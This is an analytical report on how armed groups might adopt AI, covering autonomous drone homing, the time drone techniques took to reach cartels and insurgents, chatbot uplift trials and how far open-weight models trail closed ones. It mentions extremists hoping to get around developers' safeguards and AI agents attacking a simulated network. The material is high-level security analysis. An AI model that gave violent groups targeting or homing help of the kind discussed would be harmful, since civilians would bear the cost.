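Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, thinks armed groups can make do with much worse software than an army needs. An army that lets a drone find its own targets worries about hitting the wrong people and wasting an expensive weapon. Terrorists have often accepted inaccurate weapons because they attack civilians, who are easy to find and don't hide or jam drones. *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) argues that free vision models running on a drone could already tell vehicles apart by size, or people by their clothing. Such rough distinctions would be useless to most soldiers but could be enough for someone who wants to kill members of a particular group. Fishman expects such attacks within the next few years.

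The Zaporizhzhia strike is evidence for this view. The drone failed by a military engineer's standards because it did not reach the tanks it was searching for, but it killed a 19-year-old student and two men. An attacker who wanted only to frighten a city might have considered the strike a success.

But a drone needs more than accuracy. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching the ground below to stored images, told Euromaidan Press that the matching software was "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well". A Ukrainian drone developer expected the hardest part to be software that takes in video, keeps track of where the drone is and turns this into steering. A group that accepts low accuracy still has to solve these problems, because a drone may kill people even if it can't tell a bus from a lorry, but probably won't if it crashes just after take-off.

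Testing is another difficulty. If Luzghin is right, Russia is launching dozens of expensive drones at a city partly to learn how well they aim. Ukrainian companies can use battlefield images and reports from the front. A small group can test its software against parked cars in a field, which may be enough for a simple job, but it can't afford to lose many drones in tests. Peterson and Chambers found Islamic State (IS) supporters discussing in October 2024 how to add cheap small computers to drones, but this doesn't show that any of them flew a drone with one.

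Armed groups would also need a reason to want the software. A terrorist who is willing to hit any civilian in a crowd can fly a drone there by hand, since most cities have no jammers. Brookings says that precision is still a real challenge for criminals "but also unnecessary", because a cheap drone can crash into a car or a rival's drug lab. Recognition software is more useful to someone who wants to be far away during the attack, has no skilled pilot, or wants to launch more drones than there are people to fly them. A group would have to value these advantages enough to give up simpler methods that already work.

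Some armed groups also want to avoid hitting civilians. Myanmar's resistance reportedly stopped flying drones in some places because jammed ones were crashing into homes. It needs software as reliable as an army's but has less money to spend on it.

Fishman seems right that armed groups can adopt AI sooner because they won't wait for software that meets military standards. Fishman also discloses having co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers. Someone with that background and commercial interest would have had good reason to cite an AI-enabled attack if one had happened, but the article, published in March 2026, treats such attacks as still to come. A year earlier, *On the Horizon* also presented the combination of AI and drones as an opportunity that extremists might take up later. The largest remaining obstacle is getting the parts to work together, unless a group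 obtains a complete homing system from a sponsor, a corrupt supplier or a battlefield.

### Chatbots as assistants

A language model could help an armed group without running on a drone. It can answer a technician's questions at any hour, translate a manual or explain an error message.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) found in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that terrorists use generative AI to make propaganda and to translate and transcribe existing material, and that an IS magazine has encouraged supporters to use AI. They found only limited evidence that the tools significantly improve a group's ability to carry out attacks. The tools make research on targets faster, but people could already study a building from a laptop. They also cite an unpublished paper by the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer, who observes that jihadis do not appear to be using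 generative AI at present and thinks they have no operational need for it. He is presumably referring to planning and fighting, since jihadis' use of it for propaganda is well established.

Glazzard and colleagues also point out that terrorists tend to choose what is cheap, reliable and close at hand. The Provisional IRA, for example, made bombs with a Swiss pocket timer meant to remind motorists that their parking was about to run out. This is a good argument against expecting terrorists to use exotic weapons, but a weaker one against expecting them to use chatbots, which are now about as cheap and close at hand as the timer was. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that AI will strengthen existing trends, such as attacks by lone actors, more than it will create new kinds of terrorism.

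The best-known criminal cases involve people who acted more or less alone. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, had talked to a chatbot "girlfriend" about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. The chatbot gave him company but no technical training. In January 2025 an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Four months later a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. According to an FBI affidavit, he had researched explosives with an AI chat program. These official accounts describe real use of AI but don't show how much the answers helped. Livelsberger was a special forces soldier who had presumably learned a lot about weapons in the army, and the other bomber could have found similar material with a search engine.

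None of these cases involved a drone. Peterson and Chambers mention no chatbot in their account of the Phoenix drone plot, though they did find IS supporters who hoped to get around the limits that developers place on AI assistance.

AI developers publish reports on people they catch misusing their models, but these contain little about drones. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 mostly covered hacking, extortion and fraud, and OpenAI's reports from that year focused on influence campaigns, scams and cyberattacks. A company can search only its own records, where a cartel technician's questions look like a hobbyist's. If the technician runs an open-weight model on a laptop, the developer has no record.

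### Can a chatbot replace a teacher?

Experiments give better information about what a chatbot adds, because researchers can compare people who have one with people who don't. The most relevant large trial comes from biology, and the research organisation Active Site reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could use both the internet and the leading language models of the time. Both groups then spent weeks in a real laboratory attempting tasks that professionals learn by doing.

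Only 5.2 per cent of the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without, or about four people against five. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent, but chance could still explain it. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely. The trial therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, but it makes it unlikely that models of that age could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

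Results look very different when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on difficult biology problems and found that those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. Part of the difference between the two trials must come from the practical skill that laboratory work requires. A model can supply the right answer to a written question, but a person in a laboratory also has to notice, for example, that a liquid has gone cloudy and know that this matters.

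Anthropic ran a small experiment that comes closer to drones. For *Project Fetch* (2025), it split eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams and asked each to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team using Anthropic's model, Claude, finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and getting data from its sensors. The team with Claude also sent its robot charging towards the other team's table, because nobody had checked how far away the table was. Two teams are too few to measure anything precisely, and people who work at an AI company know more about computers than most insurgents do. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

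If these results carry over, a chatbot would help a drone unit's technician most. It could explain a setting, find a fault in code or suggest why two components won't work together. It would help a new pilot less, because a beginner needs flying time more than a better explanation. Its help with a mistake like the overlong lead on the lasers that Collins studied would fall somewhere in between. The builder would not think to ask about the lead, but a model given a photograph of the apparatus might identify the problem, though neither biology trial shows how often it would.

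A chatbot also has some advantages over the teachers that armed groups have found online. It doesn't disappear halfway through a course, as the organiser of the 2011 explosives lessons did, and someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't risk learning from an undercover agent. But the chatbot may give a wrong answer that sounds confident, and a beginner would struggle to notice the mistake.

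The main reason for caution is that the laboratory trial and *Project Fetch* both used models from 2025. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, especially at writing and testing software, so the trials are a better guide to the least a chatbot can do for a beginner than to the most. The improvement probably matters more for code than for flying. Armed groups have so far lacked engineers who can make recognition, navigation and steering work together on one aircraft. That job is much closer to the on-screen work, where models already helped beginners a great deal, than to the laboratory bench work. A group would still have to crash some drones to find out whether the code worked.

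## How long does a new drone technique take to reach armed groups?

Russian forces were using terminal homing by January 2024, and almost three years later nobody has publicly documented it on an armed group's drone. Whether that is a long time depends on how long other techniques took to reach armed groups. Each of those delays is measured from the technique's first documented use to its first documented use by an armed group, and either date can be wrong.

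### Dating four techniques

The Islamic State (IS) released footage of drones dropping munitions in January 2017. It had probably been using drones this way for some months by then, and Ginn and Goodwin use 2016 as the start date.

Euromaidan Press' *Fourth house. Blue doors* (2026) dates the first successful FPV strike to 10 June 2022, when three Ukrainian soldiers hit a Russian target. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister recalled the date four years later, but it is fairly consistent with reports from the time. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian military converts FPV drone into “kamikaze”* shows a frame from a Ukrainian FPV attack in July 2022, and CleanTechnica's *FPV Drones Fly Into Buildings To Deliver Bombs in Ukraine* (2022) reproduces a post of 29 July about another brigade's drone.

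Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing* gives dates for both homing and fibre-optic control. On 6 January 2024, a Ukrainian analyst reported intercepting video from a Russian drone that could lock on to targets by itself. In March, Ukrainian forces found a Russian drone with a coil of fibre-optic cable. ADF's *Malian Insurgents Attack With Drones* (2026) credits Ukrainian soldiers with the first fibre-optic drones, but that is probably wrong, since somebody proposed the idea at a Ukrainian defence ministry hackathon in January 2024 and nobody pursued it because the cable was considered too fragile.

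| Technique and originator | Later group | First documented use | Lag in months | Evidence for the later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped explosives (IS, January 2017) | Mexican cartels | October 2017 | 9 | Police seized an armed drone |
| Dropped explosives | Mexican cartels | April 2021 | 51 | Defence secretary confirmed attacks |
| Dropped explosives | Myanmar's resistance | December 2021 | 59 | ACLED's records |
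| Dropped explosives | JNIM | September 2023 | 80 | Analyst's report |
| Dropped explosives | ISWAP | December 2024 | 95 | UN and analyst's reports |
| Dropped explosives | Al-Shabaab | None by October 2025 | At least 105 | Analyst's report |
| FPV attacks (Ukraine, June 2022) | PKK | June 2024 | 24 | Social media post |
| FPV attacks | Hezbollah | 2024 | 19–29 | Analysts' reports |
| FPV attacks | Mexican cartels | April 2025 | 34 | Video of a recovered drone |
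| FPV attacks | Colombian groups | June 2025 | 36 | Analyst's report |
| Fibre-optic control (Russia, March 2024) | PKK | May 2025 | 14 | Social media post |
| Fibre-optic control | FLA | July 2025 | 16 | The group's own images |
| Fibre-optic control | Myanmar's resistance | By August 2025 | 17 or less | Analysts' reports, which others dispute |
| Fibre-optic control | Hezbollah | March 2026 | 24 | The group's own video |
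| Fibre-optic control | Mexican cartels | October 2026 | 31 | Report of seized drones |
| Terminal homing (Russia, January 2024) | None | None by December 2026 | About 35 so far | – |

Some of the later dates are uncertain. The earliest reported fibre-optic drone attack by an armed group, the PKK, comes from METIS's *UAV event in Iraq on Sat 3rd May 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of explosive incidents that copies a social media post and marks it as unverified. Eight weeks later, Militarnyi described a video of another PKK attack in which the spool of cable is visible, so if the first report is wrong, the lag is only about two months longer. SpaceWar reported that the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) released images of its own fibre-optic drone in July 2025.

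Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier, writes that resistance groups in Myanmar adopted fibre-optic FPV drones to evade the army's jammers. Fenix Insight's *Rising use of one-way attack FPV drones by state and non-state actors* also lists Myanmar's armed groups among the users. Arnold, however, wrote that the rebels had still not switched in 2025. Perhaps only a few units had tried the drones.

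The table's date for the cartels' use of fibre-optic drones could be a year too late. Ginn and Goodwin reported that Mexican criminals had them in October 2025, and the Jalisco cartel had experimented with them, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of the NCITE study. But the firmest evidence is Corpi (2026), *Fiber-optic drones seized in Sinaloa raise concerns in Mexico*. The table has no fibre-optic entry for Colombia because the claim that they are used there rests on an AI-based risk platform, summarised in Small Wars Journal.

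The lags appear to shrink, from as much as eight years for dropped explosives to under three for fibre-optic control. This is partly because fibre-optic drones were only 33 months old in December 2026, so no group could yet have taken longer than that to adopt them. A fairer comparison uses the first 33 months of each technique. In that time, one group in the table had an armed quadcopter, two had FPV drones, and five had fibre-optic ones. This suggests that techniques are spreading faster, though the table leaves out groups with no firm date, such as HTS, and researchers now look harder for techniques that resemble those used in Ukraine. Fibre-optic control is also a small step for a group that already flies FPV drones, as the PKK had for almost a year before adopting it.

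### From a first attempt to skilled use

The first documented use of a technique may be a single failed attempt, as the Jalisco cartel's first known FPV attack apparently was. Repeated use means a series of attacks over weeks or months. Skilled use means regularly hitting defended targets, and it is much harder to date because groups publish their hits but not their misses.

Hezbollah took more than a year to go from limited to heavy use of first-person-view (FPV) drones. Meir Amit Center's *Hezbollah Uses First Person View Drones Againt Israel* describes limited use in the war that ended in November 2024, and TWZ's *Hezbollah Ramping Up FPV Drone Attacks On IDF In Lebanon* also dates the group's first use to 2024. Heavy use began only after fighting resumed in March 2026, 45 months after Ukraine's first FPV strike. By then the group seems to have been well prepared. Long War Journal's *Israeli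 forces face challenges as Hezbollah ramps up use of FPV drones* (2026) cites a report in Hezbollah's newspaper that the group spent the 15 months after the ceasefire modifying drones for fibre-optic control. Israeli officials allege that its drone unit in southern Lebanon has 100 specialised operators.

The ceasefire also distorts Hezbollah's apparent lag in adopting fibre-optic drones. C4ISRNET dates Hezbollah's first attack video to late March 2026, ten months after the PKK's reported attack, but for most of that time the group had little chance to show what it could do. Its engineers may have had working drones long before the video.

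The PKK probably began FPV drone attacks before the first dated report of them. That report, a post of 30 June 2024 reproduced in Middle East Eye's *PKK establishes drone workshops to fend off Turkish operations in Iraq*, already describes eight attacks. An Iraqi arms dealer told Middle East Eye that the group had been preparing for about a year.

The Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) also worked in private. Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, says that ISWAP probably began experimenting with armed drones in 2022 or 2023, one to three years before its first attack. That attack came nearly eight years after IS released its footage. IS's branch in Somalia took just as long, carrying out its first armed drone attack in January 2025. Belonging to IS, which pioneered the technique, evidently did not guarantee quick access to it.

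The FLA moved faster, claiming seven strikes on Malian and Russian forces in March 2026, eight months after it showed its first fibre-optic drone. ADF reports that the group sent 25 armed drones against one camp in Gao that spring. In April the government lost the town of Kidal after drone-based attacks on nearby positions, according to ADF's *Africa Corps Adds Drones in Mali* (2026). Taking a town requires more than drones, but the loss of Kidal after these attacks is better evidence of the group's skill than a propaganda video.

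The same article reports that Russia's force in Mali, the Africa Corps, began flying FPV drones only after these defeats, although Russian soldiers had flown them in Ukraine for years. Fenix Insight gives the opposite order, saying that insurgents in Africa took up FPV drones because the Russian mercenary company Wagner had used them there first. If ADF is right, even a state that already has the drones, pilots and manuals can take several years to bring them from one war to another, so a long lag doesn't always mean that a group was struggling to learn.

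### Were the cartels five to ten years behind?

Stephen Honan, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, writes that the cartels' drone programmes "have historically lagged global innovators by five to ten years". Honan gives no source for this, and the table shows shorter lags of between nine months and just over four years for dropped explosives, just under three years for FPV drones and at most 31 months for fibre-optic control.

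Honan's own example also gives a gap of only about four years. The article says that cartels began dropping grenades roughly five years earlier, which would be around 2020, "many years" after IS did so in Syria in 2016. Even the latest start date with official support, 2021, makes the gap only about five years. KEDT (2026), a public broadcaster in Texas, reports that Mexico's defence secretary confirmed attacks in at least three states in April 2021, including one that wounded two police officers. NCTC (2025) likewise says the Jalisco cartel probably began in about 2021.

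Honan could be right about a different set of innovators. Hezbollah flew a drone over Israel in 2004, six years before the cartels' first smuggling flights in 2010. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage also mention a Hezbollah drone that reportedly carried explosives in 2006, 11 years before the Mexican seizure. But Hezbollah's drones were Iranian designs that no cartel could have bought. Once the techniques relied on shop-bought drones, the lag fell below five years. Five to ten years better describes the lag for jihadist groups in Africa, which took six and a half to eight years to copy IS's armed drones.

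### A forecast for terminal homing

The simplest way to forecast from these lags is to assume that adoption has the same chance of happening every month. The estimated rate is then the number of adoptions divided by the total time observed, and the chance of adoption within *t* years is 1 − e^(−rate × *t*).

Mexico's cartels are the best group to try the forecast on because their adoption of all three techniques that have spread can be dated. The forecast needs one rule for what counts as adoption. It uses the recovery of a drone, because that is the only kind of physical evidence that exists for all three techniques, even though a seized drone may never have flown in an attack.

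| Technique | Period observed | Months | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped explosives | January 2017 to October 2017 | 9 | Yes |
| FPV attacks | June 2022 to April 2025 | 34 | Yes |
| Fibre-optic control | March 2024 to October 2026 | 31 | Yes |
| Terminal homing | January 2024 to December 2026 | 35 | No |

That makes three adoptions in 109 months, or about 0.33 a year. At that rate, the chance that someone recovers a cartel drone with terminal homing is 28 per cent within one year, 48 per cent within two and 81 per cent within five.

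The total must include the 35 months without homing, because they are evidence that adoption can be slow. Leaving them out would raise the rate to 0.49 and the two-year chance to 62 per cent.

Changing one date lowers these estimates by about ten percentage points. If the quadcopter that police seized at a traffic stop in 2017 was a one-off, and dropped explosives are dated instead from the attacks that the defence secretary confirmed in April 2021, the total rises to 151 months and the rate falls to 0.24 a year. The chance of a new technique arriving within two years then drops from 48 to 38 per cent, and within five years from 81 to 70 per cent.

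FPV drones are a smaller test. DroneXL dates the first confirmed attack in Mexico to April 2025. A reader who distrusts that date could instead use the unexploded drone in METIS's *UAV event in Veracruz, Coxquihui area, Mexico on Thu 10th July 2025* (2025), which would add three months and lower the two-year figure by only about one point.

Better dates would not improve the estimate much, because three adoptions are too few. A standard 95 per cent interval for the rate puts the chance of adoption within two years between about 13 and 85 per cent. The estimate also depends on which techniques are counted. People notice and write about techniques that spread, while those that stay in Ukraine are rarely listed. Adding two more techniques that the cartels had not adopted after two years each would cut the two-year chance to 37 per cent.

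The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Homing was a rare experiment in early 2024 and is now common in Ukraine, so the chance of a cartel buying a finished system has presumably risen. But cartels may not want it as long as ordinary drones get through. It seems reasonable to treat adoption by the end of 2028 as a serious possibility, without relying much on the 48 per cent figure.

### What contact between groups would change

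Groups may learn from one another, which a constant rate doesn't account for. The Bass model does, though the marketing scholar Frank Bass published it in 1969 to forecast sales of household goods. In this model, the chance that someone who has not yet adopted a product will do so in the next year is roughly *p* + *q* × *F*, where *F* is the share of possible users who already have it. The number *p* measures the effect of outside information such as advertising, and *q* measures the effect of contact with adopters.

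For armed groups, *p* would cover online tutorials and footage from Ukraine, and *q* would cover allies, defectors and trainers from other armed groups. With good estimates of both, researchers could largely work out how much of the spread happens through online channels.

Very different values of *p* and *q* can produce similar adoption rates in the early years. In a hypothetical set of 50 groups that could use fibre-optic drones, five already do, so *F* is 0.1. If only outside information matters, with *p* at 0.10 and *q* at zero, each remaining group has a 10 per cent chance of adopting in the next year. If contact matters a great deal, with *p* at 0.05 and *q* at 0.5, the chance is also 10 per cent. Once 25 groups have the drones, the chance is still 10 per cent in the first case but 30 per cent in the second.

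Before any group had adopted the technique, the first case would have produced about five adoptions a year and the second about 2.5. Five dated adoptions, several of them uncertain by months, are not enough to tell the two cases apart. It is also unclear whether 50 is the right number of groups, because a list of every armed group in the world would include many that have no use for a fibre-optic drone.

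Even good adoption dates might not show whether armed groups learned a technique through contact with one another or from outside information. The PKK, the FLA and reportedly Myanmar's rebels all had fibre-optic drones within about four months of one another in 2025. They could have watched the same videos, or suppliers could have started selling the parts more widely. The FLA may also have had Ukrainian instructors. It is unclear how the model would account for them, because they would be personal contacts from outside the population of armed groups.

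Contact may also matter most after a group has adopted drones. Dass reports that Hussein Ghulam, a colonel linked to the FLA's drone operations, joined JNIM in mid-2024, and that JNIM's drone activity has increased since. Ghulam plausibly brought drone skills with him, which would be an exception to the picture of JNIM as self-taught. But JNIM had carried out its first armed drone attack in September 2023, so a Bass model would already count it as an adopter and would not capture anything Ghulam taught its fighters.

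### A learning curve or a series of bursts?

*Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) describes four stages in which a single armed group takes up a consumer technology. In the first stage, early adoption, the group tries the technology and usually does badly. In the second, iteration, companies improve the product for their ordinary customers, and the group adapts along with it. In the third, breakthrough, the group's success rate rises sharply. In the fourth, called competition, governments and companies respond, and the outcome is uncertain.

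They present this as a common pattern with exceptions. Some groups never succeed, and others do very well on the first attempt and worse afterward. They also warn against calling clumsy early attempts failures, because a group learns from them much as a company learns by selling a rough first version of a product.

Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage's *On the Horizon* looks at many groups and borrows the idea of punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology, in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. By its account, drone terrorism was fairly stable until 2014, apart from state-backed groups such as Hezbollah. IS then armed commercial drones on a large scale, and from 2018 to 2024 other groups mostly copied it, with the Houthis' long-range drones as the main exception.

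The accounts are compatible, since one group's breakthrough can start a burst of copying by others, but they suggest different warning signs. A government should watch what a group is doing badly now if Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues are right, and distant wars if Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage are right.

ISWAP fits the learning curve well, with reconnaissance flights from 2020, experiments two or three years later and an attack in 2024. Myanmar's resistance fits the competition stage, since jamming took away much of its advantage. Fibre-optic drones fit the curve poorly, because consumer companies did not drive the improvements. Fenix Insight points out that the commercial sector would regard a return to cables as a step backwards. Armies developed the technique because they were jamming each other, and at least two groups outside Ukraine had it within a year and a half, which looks much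 more like a burst.

The plateau from 2018 to 2024 is less convincing. Myanmar's drone war and most of the cartels' bombing began in that period. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage could reasonably leave both out because they were writing about violent extremist organisations, but the plateau therefore depends partly on which groups they counted. Haugstvedt's worldwide count of drone attacks by non-state groups rose more than sevenfold from 2018 to 2023, but methods changed less, and most of the attacks used kinds of drone that already existed.

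Most African groups flew drones for reconnaissance before they armed them, so Dass expects it to be "only a matter of time" before al-Shabaab and IS's branch in Mozambique arm theirs. The forecast may well come true, but Dass sets no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong. Al-Shabaab used a drone to coordinate and film an assault on an American base in Kenya in January 2020, and had still not made an armed drone attack when Dass wrote in October 2025.

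### Did the new burst arrive?

In March 2025 Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage forecast that the war in Ukraine would set off another burst of drone activity among terrorists, with changes in speed, scale and range. They also expected AI to make attacks more precise.

The forecast was right about speed, which partly meant fast FPV drones. Within 15 months, cartels and Colombian groups had begun using them, and Hezbollah had gone from occasional to heavy use. But the forecast was somewhat late, because the PKK and Hezbollah were already flying FPV drones in 2024, and HTS used them that year in the offensive that overthrew Assad.

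Drone attacks have also become more frequent. Colombia's defence ministry counted more than five times as many in 2025 as in 2024, and insurgent drone attacks in Africa almost tripled. ACLED describes "more sophisticated drone warfare" on both sides of a battle at Anéfis in northern Mali. Part of the increase would have happened without any new technique, because some of these wars intensified. Armed groups also still use far fewer drones than Ukraine and Russia, which use thousands a month. Even the FLA's attack at Gao, with 25 drones, was unusually large for an armed group.

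There is less sign of the expected change in range. The Houthis could already reach Tel Aviv in 2024, and the groups that have taken up FPV drones since the forecast mostly attack targets fairly close to them. Nobody has yet documented an armed group's drone that uses AI to home in on a target by itself.

The forecast gave no deadline and no number of attacks or new users that would count as a burst, so a sceptic could attribute the whole increase to ordinary growth. The best evidence against that view is that fibre-optic drones reached Iraq, Mali, Lebanon and Mexico within about a year and a half. But most of the new users are cartels or insurgents fighting wars. Many readers of such forecasts worry about terrorists in Western countries, whose drone plots have continued to end mostly in arrests.

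## Does the spread of drones predict the spread of more advanced AI?

The history of drones is a useful guide only to AI capabilities that share the features that helped drones spread. Security writers often treat drones and AI as a single technology. In *Leveling the Battlefield*, Tran argues that armed groups can obtain AI far more easily than fighter aircraft or nuclear weapons, and supports this largely with drone attacks, including 440 between 2016 and 2020. But people presumably flew most of those drones by hand or set their courses in advance, so the attacks are poor evidence about AI.

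### What made drones easy to copy

Five features helped drones spread. Shops sold the hardware cheaply. A large hobby community had already written the flight software and was happy to explain it. Anyone could see the results in videos of drones hitting tanks. Feedback was quick, because a pilot who misjudges a gap finds out within a second. Armed groups could also tolerate failure, since a group that loses four $700 drones and hits its target with the fifth has spent $3,500, about a twentieth of the price of one Switchblade.

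The table applies these features to four AI capabilities. The entries are judgements, and the last two rows matter most.

| | Recognition and homing on one drone | Coordination of many drones | Analysis and planning with language models | Cyber operations by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap consumer hardware | Yes | Each drone is cheap, but dozens are not | Yes, for smaller models | Yes, since groups can rent it |
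| Large hobby community | Partly | Small | Yes, but not for military planning | Yes |
| Visible results | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Quick feedback | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tolerance of failure | High against civilians, lower against armies | Moderate | Low | High |
| Scarcest input | Engineering skill, then realistic training images | Hardware | Data about the target | Model weights, then skill |
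| Is AI progress removing the shortage? | Skill: yes. Images: slowly | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, within months |

Homing by a single drone has most of these features, and a test flight quickly shows whether the drone followed the right car. The main shortage is still engineers who can make the parts work together. Coding models are reducing that shortage, and Fishman expects AI to turn mediocre engineers into good ones.

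Realistic training images are harder to replace, even though models are getting better at understanding pictures. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports that scores on a test about photographs of furniture assembly rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. But the models that do well on such tests are generally far too large for a small drone's computer, and partly assembled furniture is easier to see than a camouflaged vehicle at dusk.

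Coordinated drones share information and divide up the work in flight. The drones used in the 2018 attack on Khmeimim and the Azawad Liberation Front's attack at Gao may not have done this, since each could have followed its own course or had its own pilot. Fishman counts coordination among the capabilities that depend on expensive computing systems, which states and large firms control. That probably overstates the computing power needed for a few dozen drones, but the drones themselves are a real obstacle. A coding model can write the program, but a group still needs dozens of drones for each realistic test, will lose some every time, and has to keep them in contact despite jamming.

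Planning with a language model is the easiest of the four to start, because it needs only a phone, but it is also the hardest to learn from. A group can test a plan only by carrying it out, and if the attack fails, it may not know whether the plan, the fighters or bad luck was to blame. Data is the scarcest input, since a model can't provide the guards' shift times at a particular army post unless somebody has observed them. A group that already has a lot of data could benefit more. Cartels that make hundreds of reconnaissance flights a day probably record more video than their members can watch, though nobody has shown that they use AI to sort it.

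Cyber operations have nearly all the features, some to a greater degree than drones. A beginner can practise at home on their own computers without drawing the neighbours' attention, and learns almost at once whether an attempt worked. Failed attempts also cost very little. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had AI agents attack a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full run cost roughly $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

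The scarce input for cyber operations is the weights of a capable enough model, which developers publish for free some months after closed models reach the same level. An attacker still needs the skill to turn a break-in into money or damage. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three real operations in which AI did much of the work: an espionage campaign reported in late 2025, the July 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face, and an August 2026 operation by suspected Chinese state actors against government organisations in Asia. Booz Allen, which has a commercial interest in cyber defence, attributes none of them to a cartel, insurgency or militia.

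### How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban a user, but nobody can do that to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long the best capabilities stay under a developer's control.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this gap by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day each day since, so estimates made on release day show the gap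 at its smallest. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Other estimates use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, so developers can't see the questions in advance.

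| Who measured | What they measured | Date of estimate | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
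| Epoch AI | Understanding furniture photographs | September 2026 | 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | After January 2025 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | After January 2025 | 8–10 months |

General scores alone might therefore make open-weight models seem closer to closed ones than they are. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, which would explain why the gap roughly doubles on private tests. According to 4o4 AI's summary of *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert finds closed models more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, but is surprised that closed developers' advantage in computing power has not widened the gap.

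By AISI's measure, the cyber gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Barry's later figure is at the upper end of that range, but it comes from a different test and a newer model, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. CAISI, a US government body, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

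Many leading open-weight models are too large for a home computer. A group can rent servers, but the rental company may notice what the group is doing. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost under $2,500, according to a copy of Epoch's page kept by Longterm Wiki. Epoch warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. The computer on a cheap drone is much weaker than a gaming card, so these figures are a poor guide to homing.

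The price of using AI is also falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $100–200 in a year and $10–40 in two. By contrast, farm drones roughly doubled in price in Myanmar when China restricted exports.

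### Wider access and a continuing lead

Inventors often keep their advantage even when a capability becomes cheap for everyone. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why. It expresses a model's performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money spent on computing power for training. The function *f* improves over time as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. This reduces the money needed to reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and increases the performance that a given amount of money can buy (the performance effect).

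Their example of the access effect is an image classifier with 93 per cent accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For more recent models, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If the price of computing power stayed the same, a model that cost $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million in a year, $2.8 million in two years and less than $500,000 in three. A company that still had $100 million to spend could train a model next year that would cost $600 million today, so it would stay ahead of smaller developers even as they improved.

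The lead may even grow, because the richest companies keep spending more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, and that 72 per cent of the world's new capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States.

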